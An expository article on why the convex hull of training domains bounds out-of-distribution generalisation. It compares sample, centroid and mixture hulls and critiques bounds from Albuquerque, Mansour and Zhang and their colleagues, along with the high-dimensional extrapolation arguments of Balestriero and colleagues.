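# The convex hull of training domains as a limit on out-of-distribution generalisation

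## Domains, embeddings and three kinds of convex hull

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on several kinds of data, called domains, so that it also does well on a kind unavailable during training. Models often fail when conditions change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, mention self-driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light or weather, and medical systems that learn from one hospital's data and then fail at other health centres. Theoretical work often uses a geometric shape, the convex hull, to describe which new domains a model can handle. On this account, a model generalises to whatever lies inside the hull of its training domains, with no guarantee outside it.

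Suppose a network is trained to name the animal or object in photographs and paintings (the source domains), then tested on cartoons and sketches (the target domains). All four domains come from PACS, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because the domains in earlier benchmarks were all photographs that differed only in camera or composition.

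*Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) defines a domain as a probability distribution over inputs together with a rule that labels them. In the domain "photographs", for example, the distribution makes some arrays of pixels likely (fur, shadows, blurred backgrounds) and others practically impossible, and the rule gives a picture of a horse the label "horse". Most of the theory assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes between domains but the rule stays the same. A target domain is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its distribution differs from that of the training data.

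No guarantee can cover every possible target domain because, as Albuquerque and colleagues point out, for any fixed predictor one can construct a distribution on which it does badly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask why anyone assumes that a network trained only on photorealistic pictures should be able to classify cartoons. The convex hull of the training domains is one way to specify which targets a predictor can reasonably be expected to handle.

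Theorists rarely apply the convex hull to raw pixels. An image network has an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a classifier, which predicts a label from the embedding. ResNet-18, a small standard image network, produces embeddings of 512 numbers, so each picture becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a domain as a distribution over embeddings.

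Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) trains such a network by simply pooling the data from all source domains and minimising the average error on the pool. It includes nothing designed specifically for new domains, but it is hard to beat. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, choosing settings with held-back data from the source domains. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, and the best purpose-built method averaged 67.2%.

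### Hull, affine hull and span

A convex combination of points is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the convex hull of a set of points is the collection of all their convex combinations. For two points a and b, these are the points θa + (1 − θ)b with θ between 0 and 1, so the hull is the segment that joins a and b. A drawing in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex sets* also marks values of θ outside this range, including θ = 1.2, which gives a point beyond a, and θ = −0.2, which gives a point beyond b.

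If the weights must still sum to one but may be negative, the result is the affine hull, here the line through a and b. With no condition on the weights, the result is the span, which is the plane through a, b and the origin unless all three lie on one line. For three points that are not on one line, the convex hull is a filled triangle and the affine hull is the plane containing it. If that plane does not contain the origin, the span is all of three-dimensional space.

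Negative weights exaggerate the differences between domains. If paintings differ from photographs in some embedding mainly by having less fine texture, a weight of 1.2 on paintings and −0.2 on photographs gives a point with even less texture than the average painting. A cartoon might lie at that point, which is in the affine hull but outside the convex hull.

Nobody can draw a hull in 512 dimensions, and listing its faces is impractical too, because their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. Testing a single point is much easier. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, do it with a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Call the training points x₁, …, xₙ and the test point z. The program looks for weights y₁, …, yₙ such that

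- y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ = z, which is one equation per coordinate;
- y₁ + … + yₙ = 1;
- every yᵢ is at least 0.

The solver only checks whether such weights exist, so there is nothing to optimise. If it finds them, they prove that z is inside the hull. If none exist, z is outside, and in some direction it lies further out than every training point.

If the training points are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (1, 1) is inside their convex hull, with weights ½, ¼ and ¼. The point (3, 3) needs a weight of ¾ on each of the last two points, so the first weight must be −½ for the total to be 1. Convex hull weights can't be negative, so (3, 3) is outside. Barbiero and colleagues omit this nonnegativity condition from the program as printed. Without it, the program would test membership of the affine hull, which contains (3, 3).

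Hull membership is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't measure how far outside the hull a point lies or how much data surrounds it. Barbiero and colleagues note that a point just outside the hull, close to known examples, may be easier for a model than a point well inside it where training data is sparse.

### Three objects with one name

Much confusion in this literature comes from the word "hull", which authors apply to three different things.

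The sample hull is the convex hull of the individual training points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines a model as interpolating when a new input falls inside this hull and extrapolating otherwise. The paper applies this definition to both pixels and embeddings. Each image is classified separately, so one cartoon may fall inside the hull and another outside it.

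The centroid hull is the convex hull of the source domains' mean embeddings, or centroids. Li and colleagues summarised domains in roughly this way when they measured how far apart the domains of PACS are by comparing each domain's average network features. With photographs and paintings as sources, the centroid hull is a line segment, and with three sources it is at most a triangle, however many dimensions the embedding has. Cartoons, as the target domain, are then tested by whether the mean embedding of the cartoons lies in this hull. Centroids computed from the training data are averages of training points, so the centroid hull always lies within the sample hull.

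Each point in the mixture hull is a whole distribution. Albuquerque and colleagues define the hull as the set of all distributions π₁P₁ + … + πₙPₙ, where the P's are the source domains and the π's are non-negative and sum to one. For example, a sample from one such mixture is a photograph with probability 0.3 and a painting with probability 0.7. An earlier paper, *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017), treats a target that is a mixture of the sources in unknown proportions. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) uses the same definition as Albuquerque and colleagues and extends it to pairs of inputs and labels. Theorems about "the convex hull of the source domains" are usually about this hull. Pooled training data is one point in it, with proportions set by the sizes of the datasets.

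A one-dimensional example shows how the three hulls differ. The two sources are narrow Gaussians (bell curves) centred at −1 and +1, and the target is a Gaussian centred at 0. All three have standard deviation 0.1.

The target's centroid is 0, halfway between the source centroids, so it is inside the centroid hull. The sample hull is the interval from the lowest training point to the highest, roughly −1.3 to 1.3 for an ordinary dataset, and it contains practically every target point. But no mixture of the sources resembles the target. Changing the proportions raises one hump and lowers the other, but the gap between them stays almost empty. Whatever the proportions, only about one source draw in 3.5 million lands within half a unit of zero, where virtually all of the target lies. The equal mixture has the same mean as the target, but its variance is 1.01, compared with 0.01 for the target.

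Suppose a classifier must learn to give positive numbers one label and negative numbers another. A model that puts its boundary at 0.4 makes essentially no mistakes on either source, but it gives nearly every target point the same label and gets half of them wrong. A model that puts its boundary at 0 is right on all three domains. The training data can't distinguish the two models, so a model that does well on the sources may either succeed or fail on a target outside the mixture hull.

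A target domain in the mixture hull is also in the centroid hull, because the mean of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' means. If 30% of the target's pictures come from photographs and 70% from paintings, its mean embedding is 0.3 times the photograph centroid plus 0.7 times the painting centroid, which lies on the segment between them. The converse is false, as the Gaussians show, because different distributions can have the same mean.

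The two hulls coincide in a special case. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Generalization via Multidomain Discriminant Analysis*, represent each domain by a kernel mean embedding, which is the average of its inputs after each has been mapped into a much larger space of functions. If the kernel is characteristic, two distributions have the same mean only if they are identical, so a target whose mean is a weighted average of the source means must be the corresponding mixture of the sources. In an ordinary network layer, different distributions can have the same centroid, so a result about centroids there does not carry over to mixtures.

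A target in the mixture hull contains no kind of input that the sources lack, though the proportions can differ. If a certain sort of picture appears no more than once in a million draws from either photographs or paintings, the same is true of any mixture of the two. An archive with nine paintings to every photograph is in the hull, but a set of pictures that each look half painted and half photographed is outside it unless the sources already had such pictures, because mixing takes each picture whole from one source. The mixture hull is therefore fairly small in pixel space, and line sketches on a white background are surely outside it.

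In embedding space, whether a domain lies inside the mixture hull depends on the encoder. An encoder that ignores style may map a cartoon horse and a photographed horse to the same embedding, so cartoons may fall inside the mixture hull of the embeddings even though they were outside the mixture hull of the pixels. A domain inside the pixel hull cannot end up outside the embedding hull, because an encoder turns a mixture of inputs into the same mixture of embeddings. An encoder that mapped every picture to a single vector would bring all domains inside, but it would be useless because it would also discard the information needed to predict the labels. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore look for an encoder that removes information about the domain and keeps what separates the classes.

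Real targets are rarely exact mixtures of the sources, so the theory uses a distance from the hull. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey of the field, defines it as the distance from the target to the nearest mixture of the sources, and this distance is one term in a bound on the target error. It is measured with the H-divergence, which is based on how well classifiers of a given type can tell two domains apart. On the scale that Albuquerque and colleagues use, the H-divergence runs from 0 to 2. A target's distance from the hull therefore depends partly on the type of classifier. The Gaussian target scores almost exactly 2 if the classifiers include the rule "within half a unit of zero", but about 1 if they can only make a single cut along the line.

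Whether a domain lies between its sources also depends partly on the choice of geometry, because mixing is not the only way to go from one distribution to another. Wang, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, treat the set of domains as a Wasserstein space, in which the distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to move the probability of one so that it matches the other. In that geometry, the narrow Gaussian at 0 is halfway between the Gaussians at −1 and +1, although no mixture can approach it.

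### Test sets and three views

Three test sets recur in the experiments.

- Rotated MNIST, which Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues (2015), in *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders*, introduced, consists of handwritten digits in six domains, turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees.
- PACS has 9,991 pictures in seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) and four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
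- DomainNet, from Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, has about 0.6 million pictures in 345 classes and six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings from an online game, photographs and sketches.

The usual procedure is to hold out each domain in turn and train on the others. In Rotated MNIST, the domains can be ordered by angle. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out an angle from the middle of the range, ERM scored about 99%; for the two ends, 0 and 75 degrees, it scored 95.6% and 96.7%. These results fit the idea that models do better between their training domains than beyond them. But a digit turned by 30 degrees is not a pixel average of digits turned by 15 and 45, and a mixture of those two domains contains few digits at 30 degrees, apart from those produced by the natural slant of people's handwriting. The middle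 angles are between the others in much the same sense as the Gaussian at 0.

Researchers draw three different conclusions from this. The first is that guarantees end at the mixture hull. *Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization* (2022) assumes that the target lies inside it, on the ground that generalisation to an arbitrary unseen domain would otherwise be unattainable. Balestriero and colleagues argue that the sample hull is a poor guide to performance, because in high dimensions new inputs almost never fall inside it and models do well regardless. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), hold that a model can generalise beyond the mixture hull if it is trained to handle larger versions of the differences among its source domains.

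The claims about guarantees and about high dimensions concern different hulls, so they conflict less than they seem to. A new photograph from a source domain will nearly always lie outside the sample hull, even though its domain is in the mixture hull by definition.

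## The view that guarantees end at the hull

The idea of a guarantee that covers mixtures of the training domains comes from work on combining predictors. In *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (2008), Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh considered a learner who has a separate predictor for each source domain and must combine them for a target that mixes the sources in some proportion. They were motivated partly by speech recognition, where developers often keep the trained models but not the hundreds of gigabytes of recordings used to train them, so they can't pool the data and retrain.

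### Combining predictors for a mixture

Averaging the predictors can fail badly even when every predictor is perfect on its own source. Mansour and colleagues give a counterexample with only two possible inputs, a and b. One source always produces a, whose correct label is 1, and the other always produces b, whose correct label is 0. The first predictor always outputs 1 and the second always outputs 0. Any weighted average of the two outputs the same value z for every input, so its loss is 1 − z on a and z on b. On an equal mixture of the sources, its average loss is ½ whatever the weights.

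The remedy is to weight each predictor by how likely its source is to have produced the input. On input a, all the weight goes to the predictor that is right about a. Mansour and colleagues prove that if the learner knows the target's proportions, this rule's loss is no higher than the highest loss that any predictor has on its own source. They also prove that a single rule of this kind can come arbitrarily close to the same guarantee for every mixture, so the learner doesn't need to know the proportions.

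The second proof uses the fact that, if all domains share one labelling rule, a fixed predictor's loss on a mixture is the weighted average of its losses on the sources. A network that is wrong on 4% of photographs and 10% of paintings is wrong on 7% of an equal mixture, and on between 4% and 10% of any other mixture. Its loss on any target inside the mixture hull is therefore no higher than its loss on the worst source. This holds for any network, including one trained by pooling the data.

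*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012; first presented in 2009) extended the guarantee to targets outside the hull. The guarantee weakens as the target moves away from the hull, depending on how much more probable some inputs are under the target than under the nearest mixture of sources. If no input is more than five times as likely under the target as under that mixture, a loss of at most 4% on the sources implies a loss of at most 20% on the target. If the ratio is five only on average over the target's inputs, the bound rises to the square root of 5 × 0.04, or about 45%.

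So this guarantee extends beyond the hull, but it depends on overlap between the sources and the target. If the target contains inputs that no source produces, the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. This is presumably the normal situation for a network trained on photographs and tested on line sketches.

### The H-divergence and a lemma about mixtures

Albuquerque and colleagues measure distance with the H-divergence, which stays finite even when two domains have nothing in common. Take a set H of classifiers, each of which answers 0 or 1. For each classifier η, compare how often it answers 1 on the two domains P and Q. The divergence is twice the largest difference:

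d(P, Q) = 2 · max |Pr_P[η = 1] − Pr_Q[η = 1]|, over all η in H.

Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because there may be no single best classifier. If the best classifier answers 1 for 70% of paintings and 30% of photographs, the divergence is 0.8. In practice, researchers estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. With equal numbers of paintings and photographs, an error rate of r corresponds to a divergence of 2(1 − 2r). The classifier in the example is wrong 30% of the time, which again gives 0.8.

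The lemma at the centre of the 2019 paper is that two mixtures of the sources are never further apart than the two most distant sources. Call that largest distance ε (epsilon). To prove the lemma, fix one classifier and let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs from source i to which it answers 1. On a mixture with weights πᵢ, the fraction is the sum of the πᵢpᵢ. On a mixture with weights ρⱼ, it is the sum of the ρⱼpⱼ. Because each set of weights sums to one, the difference between the two fractions equals

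Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢρⱼ(pᵢ − pⱼ).

The products πᵢρⱼ are non-negative and sum to one, so this is a weighted average of differences between sources. Its size can't exceed the largest of those differences, which is at most ε/2. The same bound holds for every classifier in H, so twice the largest size of this average over H is at most ε.

If a classifier flags 70% of paintings and 30% of photographs, it must flag between 30% and 70% of any mixture of the two.

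### The bound for an unseen domain

The derivation starts from an existing result for one source domain and one target domain. The risk on the target, meaning the average loss there, is at most the sum of the risk on the source, the distance between the domains, and a term for any mismatch between their labelling rules. The distance is an H-divergence for a set of classifiers that mark the inputs where two predictors disagree by more than some threshold, so two domains are close if such disagreements are about equally common in both.

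Albuquerque and colleagues extend the result to several sources as follows.

- Find the mixture of the sources nearest to the target. Let πᵢ be its weights and γ (gamma) its distance from the target.
- Apply the single-source result to each source in turn and average the results with the weights πᵢ. The target risk is then at most the weighted source risk, plus the weighted average distance from the sources to the target, plus the label mismatch.
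- By the triangle inequality, the distance from a source to the target is at most the distance from the source to the nearest mixture plus the distance from that mixture to the target. The first is at most ε by the lemma, since a source is itself a mixture with all the weight on one component. The second is γ.

Together these steps give

target risk ≤ Σ πᵢRᵢ + γ + ε + label mismatch,

where Rᵢ is the risk on source i. Under covariate shift the last term is zero. If the target also lies in the mixture hull, γ is zero too, and only the source risks and ε remain.

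Suppose the two source risks are 0.04 and 0.10, the nearest mixture weights them equally, ε is 0.15 and the labelling rule is the same everywhere. The weighted source risk is then 0.07. For a target inside the hull, the bound is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22. For a target at distance 0.40, it is 0.07 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.62, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of guessing between two equally common labels. The distance can be as large as 2, while an error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound may not exclude any error rate for domains that classifiers easily tell apart.

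The bound is also looser than it needs to be. By the identity in the work of Mansour and colleagues, the risk on the target inside the hull is exactly 0.07, while the bound guarantees only that it is below 0.22. For the target outside, applying the single-source result once, with the nearest mixture as the source, gives a bound of 0.07 + 0.40 = 0.47. The term ε enters only because the proof goes through the sources one by one, and it is unnecessary when all domains share a labelling rule.

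The ε term matters because it is the only distance in the bound that one can estimate from training data, and because it is the theory's reason for making the source domains look alike. Without it, alignment needs another justification, such as bringing the target closer to the hull as a side effect. The bound doesn't show that this will happen.

### Training an encoder to make domains alike

Albuquerque and colleagues used the bound to design a training method called G2DM. It adds one discriminator per source domain to the usual encoder and classifier. Each discriminator learns to recognise embeddings from its own domain, while the encoder is trained to produce embeddings that the classifier labels correctly and the discriminators misidentify. The number of discriminators grows linearly with the number of domains, whereas it would grow quadratically if every pair of domains were compared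 separately.

They tested the method on PACS and on VLCS, a benchmark of four photograph collections that share five classes. With AlexNet, an early image network, G2DM averaged 73.6% accuracy on the unseen domain of PACS, compared with 71.6% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM). On VLCS the figures were 75.9% and 74.9%. The gains came mostly from the harder domains. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 66.2% on the sketches in PACS, and from 60.4% to 67.6% on LabelMe, one of the VLCS collections. G2DM did worse than ERM on the photographs in PACS, with 88.1% against 90.0%.

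For these results, the experimenters chose the version of each model that was most accurate on the unseen domain, which a real user couldn't do. In a separate comparison, they chose by accuracy on source data instead, and G2DM's average accuracy on PACS fell from 73.5% to 65.6%, with accuracy on sketches falling from 65.0% to 49.5%. With the newer ResNet-18, the average fell less, from 83.3% to 81.1%, and was still above the 79.2% that the rival method JiGen reached when they selected it in the same way.

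A test on brain recordings was more favourable to G2DM. The task was to classify a person's mood as positive, neutral or negative from their electroencephalogram, with each of 15 people treated as a domain. When source data was used for model selection, G2DM scored 55.8% on unseen people and ERM scored 52.0%. The labelling rule probably differs between people, so G2DM helped in a setting where covariate shift is a poor assumption.

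To check whether the distances had shrunk, Albuquerque and colleagues also trained domain classifiers on the PACS embeddings. They found that G2DM brought most of the sources closer together, except when photographs were the held-out domain. In most cases it also brought the unseen domain closer to the sources. This is some evidence for the side effect that the bound leaves out, though a target's distance from each source is not the same as its distance from the hull.

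They also use the bound to recommend collecting diverse domains, because a wider set of sources makes a new domain more likely to fall inside the hull. Their test of this gave mixed results. ERM's accuracy on Caltech-101 fell from 97.9% to 84.7% when they left the VOC2007 photographs out of the training data, but rose slightly, to 98.8%, when they left out the SUN photographs instead.

Other researchers doubt that alignment and similar methods help much. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang argue that these methods perform about as well as ERM because there are few training domains. They also prove a hardness result about how many training domains a learner needs to achieve low error on new domains.

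### Making the hull part of the definition

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, call a target domain OOD only if its distance from every mixture of the sources is greater than ε, the largest distance between sources. Most researchers call any domain OOD if it was missing from training. Under the narrower definition, such a domain can still count as in-distribution.

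With ε at 0.15, as in the example above, a target at distance 0.40 from the hull is OOD, and one at distance 0.10 is not, although it lies outside the hull. Their theorem draws the line in a different place. It sorts targets by whether they are in the hull at all, so it treats the target at 0.10 as OOD. The two cases are:

- inside the hull, target risk ≤ Σ πᵢRᵢ + 2ε + label mismatch;
- outside the hull, target risk ≤ Σ πᵢRᵢ + δ + ε + label mismatch, where δ is the distance from the hull.

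Since δ is the same quantity as γ, the outside case is the 2019 bound in different notation. The inside case is looser than the 2019 corollary because it has 2ε in place of ε, although Zhang and colleagues write that it is tighter. In the example, the new bound is 0.37, the 2019 bound is 0.22, and the true value is 0.07.

The extra ε comes from the triangle inequality. The proof adds the distance from a source to the nearest mixture and the distance from that mixture to the target, and allows ε for each. But a target inside the hull is its own nearest mixture, so the second distance is zero. The bound for targets inside the hull is tighter only in comparison with the bound for targets outside it, and only when the outside targets are OOD under the new definition, because δ then exceeds ε.

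### Experiments with more training data

The paper's experiments address the more practical question of whether error on a new domain keeps falling as the training set grows. Research on scaling had found that error falls as a power of the amount of data, and one might hope for the same on unfamiliar domains. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on increasing numbers of pictures from two sources and tested them on a third. Many of the pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

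| Task | Sources | Targets | Error as training data increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated CIFAR-10, birds or cats | Turned by 0° and 60° | 30° to 150° | Fell for small rotations; for large ones it changed direction and stayed high |
| Blurred CIFAR-10, birds or cats | Blur levels 0 and 3 | Levels 2 to 20 | Fell for light blur, but not steadily for extreme blur |
| Rotated MNIST | Turned by 0° and 30° | 15° to 60° | Fell, but levelled off at a higher error for larger angles |
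| PACS, 4 classes | Two domains | Another domain | Fell steeply on cartoons after training on sketches and paintings |
| DomainNet, 40 classes | Two domains | Another domain | Fell clearly for some combinations and little for others |
| CINIC-10 | Pictures from CIFAR-10 or from ImageNet | Pictures from the other collection | Fell steadily in both directions |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Two pairs of classes | A third pair | Fell slightly or not at all |

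More data generally helps when the target resembles the sources, but often doesn't when the shift is large. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to overfitting, because with more pictures at 0° and 60°, the network learns details of those two orientations that don't help at 135°.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the others because it tests a new task rather than a new domain. Learning to separate frogs from horses gives a network no basis for choosing which of its two labels to assign to a ship. In terms of the bound, the problem is the label mismatch. The two halves of CINIC-10, by contrast, come from different collections but both consist of ordinary photographs, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their distributions may not differ much.

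An earlier version of the paper, *Data Mixture in Training Un-assures Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), contains a linear example that helps explain the levelling-off. Each domain has two classes, distributed as bell curves of equal width. If the first source has centres at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second source has both centres shifted right by 1.2, then a single-threshold classifier trained on plenty of data from both settles at 0.6, halfway between the average positions of the two classes.

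For a target shifted by 0.6, the threshold is optimal and the error is about 16%. For a target shifted by 1.6, the class centres are at 0.6 and 2.6, so half of the first class falls on the wrong side and the overall error is about 26%. More source data won't reduce this error, because it only fixes the threshold more firmly at 0.6. Even in this example, though, the best target is a new domain midway between the sources, not a mixture of them.

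The theorem is less relevant to the error curves than Zhang and colleagues suggest. It contains no term for the number of training examples. More data can lower the source risks, but the remaining terms limit how far the bound can fall. This is consistent with error that levels off, but it gives no reason to expect error to rise.

### Attempts to extend the hull

If large shifts are the problem, enlarging the hull might solve it. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to do this on Rotated CIFAR-10, again with sources at 0° and 60°, and targets at 30° and 135°.

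Tuning the training settings on source data did not change the trends. Augmentation with random crops, flips and padding increased the error when the training set was small and reduced it when the set was larger, even at 135°. Pre-training the network on ImageNet sharply reduced the error when there were few training examples, but at 135° the error still rose again as the training set grew.

They also designed a method for choosing diverse training pictures. The encoder computes embeddings for a batch, a selector ranks the pictures, and the network trains on the top-ranked ones. The selector is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the sum of the distances between all pairs of chosen embeddings, so it learns to choose pictures whose embeddings are far apart. It uses no domain labels or information about the target.

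On Rotated CIFAR-10 and PACS, this selection did worse than ordinary training when data was scarce and better when it was plentiful. Random weighting of the images, which does not seek diversity, showed the same pattern, so it is hard to credit the whole gain to diversity.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the successes as expansion of the convex hull. They support this with error rates rather than measurements of the hull, and there are reasons to doubt it. Cropping and flipping pictures at 0° and 60° doesn't produce pictures at 135°. A subset of a fixed set of points also can't have a larger convex hull than the whole set, so choosing among the training pictures could enlarge the hull only by changing the encoder that embeds them. This may have happened, but a better encoder could also reduce error without changing the hull.

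### A missing guarantee is not a proof of failure

The paper's title claims only that mixture data "cannot ensure" generalisation, which doesn't imply that models fail outside the hull. An upper bound of 0.62 on risk allows a risk of 0.62, 0.05 or zero. A model that has learned the correct labelling rule for every possible input makes no mistakes on any target, however far away, but the bound still grows with distance.

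The earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' theorem also included a lower bound, which said that the risk on an OOD target is at least the source risk plus 2ε plus the label mismatch. This can't be right in general. If a model has the correct rule everywhere, the source risk, target risk and mismatch are all zero, so the bound would require 2ε to be zero, but 2ε is nonzero when the sources differ. The later version of the theorem has only upper bounds.

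The second paper by Mansour and colleagues contains a valid lower bound, which shows how little such results imply about any particular target. If a model is wrong on 4% of source inputs, one can construct a target in which exactly those inputs are five times as common, and the model's error rises to 20%. So *some* target at that distance is bad. But if one instead chooses another 4% of inputs, on which the model is right, and makes those five times as common, its error falls from 4% to about 3.3%. This second target is exactly as far from the source by every divergence in the paper, so distance alone can't distinguish the two.

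The experiments don't settle the question either, because they test a different kind of hull. As with the middle angles of Rotated MNIST, mixing upright pictures with pictures turned by 60° doesn't produce pictures turned by 30°, and mixing two levels of blur doesn't produce the levels in between. The targets on which more data helped are between the sources in angle or blur, but they are outside the mixture hull that the theorem describes, at least in pixel space, so if anything they are examples of success outside that hull.

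The network may embed the pictures at 30° so that they look like a mixture of the others, but Zhang and colleagues order their targets by angle, blur level or type of picture, and they acknowledge that unknown shifts can't be measured directly in practice. More narrowly, the experiments establish that for small networks like these, adding more data of the same kind is often a poor remedy for a large shift.

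### Later work that builds on the bound

The 2019 bound is still widely used, usually with one part changed. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) replaces the set of mixtures with a more general set of distributions. *MADG* (2023) keeps the convex hull and re-proves the lemma and the bound for a distance based on classification margins. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (2025) restates the theorem for recognising radio transmitters even when the receiver is new.

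Some authors go further and assume that the difficult term, γ, is zero. *Moment Alignment* (2025) derives its error bound by assuming that the target is a convex combination of the sources. *Prototypical Progressive Alignment and Reweighting for Generalizable Semantic Segmentation* (2025) starts with a single source of images, creates more by altering colours and lighting, and assumes that the target is a combination of these sources. It cites the G2DM paper for this assumption, but Albuquerque and colleagues treat it as a special case. Images of streets in an unfamiliar city are unlikely to be a mixture of recoloured versions of the training images, so a theorem that relies on this assumption gives little assurance about real targets.

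Two papers from 2026 deal with domains where the classes occur at different rates. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* gives the example of one hospital that mostly sees pneumonia and another that mostly sees enlarged hearts. Training an encoder to make the two hospitals' data look alike could then match the features of one disease to those of the other. The paper's bound adds terms for how the labels depend on the inputs in each domain and for how many examples lie close to the decision boundary, and its method avoids aligning the inputs.

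*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound without ε. The target risk is at most the weighted source risk plus the Wasserstein distance from the target to the mixture, multiplied by a constant that limits how fast the loss can change as an embedding moves. For a target in the hull, the bound reduces to the weighted source risk. Another advantage is that a domain right next to the sources counts as close even if it doesn't overlap them, whereas its H-divergence could be at the maximum if the classifier is flexible enough.

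The link from theory to training is weaker. To justify their alignment loss, Yeom and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein distances between embedded domains are at most the sum of that loss, the scatter of the embeddings and the diameter of the whole embedding space. But these distances can never exceed the diameter, so the inequality holds whatever the alignment loss is. The theorem therefore does not explain the state-of-the-art results they report on standard benchmarks.

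A guarantee for new domains doesn't have to involve a hull. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) assumes nothing about how domains are related except that some predictor does reasonably well across them. It bounds the error on new domains using a complexity measure called the domain shattering dimension. If all the domains are similar enough, sampling one is sufficient.

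## The view that almost everything lies outside the hull

The bounds in the previous section depend on whether a target domain is a mixture of the source domains. Balestriero and colleagues instead ask whether a single new input, such as a picture, falls inside the sample hull, the convex hull of the individual training points. They want to refute the common belief that models do well when they interpolate between training examples and worse when they extrapolate. With more than about 100 dimensions, they argue, no dataset of realistic size is large enough for a new point to land inside the hull. Deployed models therefore extrapolate practically all the time. Since some of them outperform people, being outside the hull can't be a sign that a model will do badly.

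Krueger and colleagues had made a similar point in 2020. When data vary in many independent ways, generalisation requires extrapolation even if the test data come from the training distribution, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional object is near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, only about one random point in 38,000 is less than 90% of the way from the centre to the surface. Nearly all the training points and new points are therefore close to the surface, and the new points tend to fall outside the flat faces that join the training points.

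### How many samples it would take

Balestriero and colleagues base their theoretical argument on a threshold from Bárány and Füredi's *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (1988). The threshold applies to N training points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As the 2021 paper states the result, the probability that a new point from the ball lies in their hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. The threshold is about 51 points for d = 20 and about 11 trillion for d = 100. Neither figure is exact, because the result is asymptotic and describes what happens as d grows without limit.

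Still, 51 points are far too few for their hull to fill most of a 20-dimensional ball. Bárány and Füredi's threshold marks when a random set stops being in convex position, meaning that at least one point lies in the hull of the others. Around that size, one or two points in the set may do so, but a particular new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull.

*Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) gives the right threshold for a single new point. The point falls inside the hull with probability e^(−x) when N is about (d/(2x))^(d/2). An even chance therefore takes roughly 390 billion points for d = 20 and 10^93 for d = 100, though these figures are again asymptotic. The correction strengthens the argument, at least for a ball.

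Covering other shapes takes much less data. Bonnet and colleagues note that if the training points are random corners of a d-dimensional cube, the number needed for their convex hull to cover most of the cube grows only roughly as 1.21^d, which is about 240 million for d = 100. That is still far more points than most datasets contain, but it shows that the number needed depends heavily on the distribution.

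### Curved data and flat subspaces

According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data such as images lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, so interpolation might be easier than it appears from these numbers. Balestriero and colleagues tested this by simulating three kinds of data.

- With Gaussian points in d dimensions, the number of samples needed for a given chance of interpolation grew exponentially with d.
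- With points on a one-dimensional curve that winds through all d dimensions, it also grew exponentially, even though a single number (the position along the curve) determines each point.
- With Gaussian points in a flat four-dimensional subspace, it stayed the same however many dimensions the surrounding space had.

The dimension that matters is therefore that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data, not that of the curved surface. For example, a circle is a one-dimensional curve, but the smallest flat subspace that contains it is a plane. The hull of some training points on the circle is a polygon, and any new point on the circle lies outside it unless it coincides with a corner.

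The dimension of the flat subspace is fragile, because a tiny variation in one more direction adds a whole dimension. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) reports that between 46.0% and 99.6% of test points in several tabular datasets are inside the hull in the main directions, which retain 99% of the variance. But on a dataset called Naval, whose inputs are nearly two-dimensional, the share falls to 1.3% when all 14 features are used, even though only the choice of coordinates has changed.

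### Tests on pixels and embeddings

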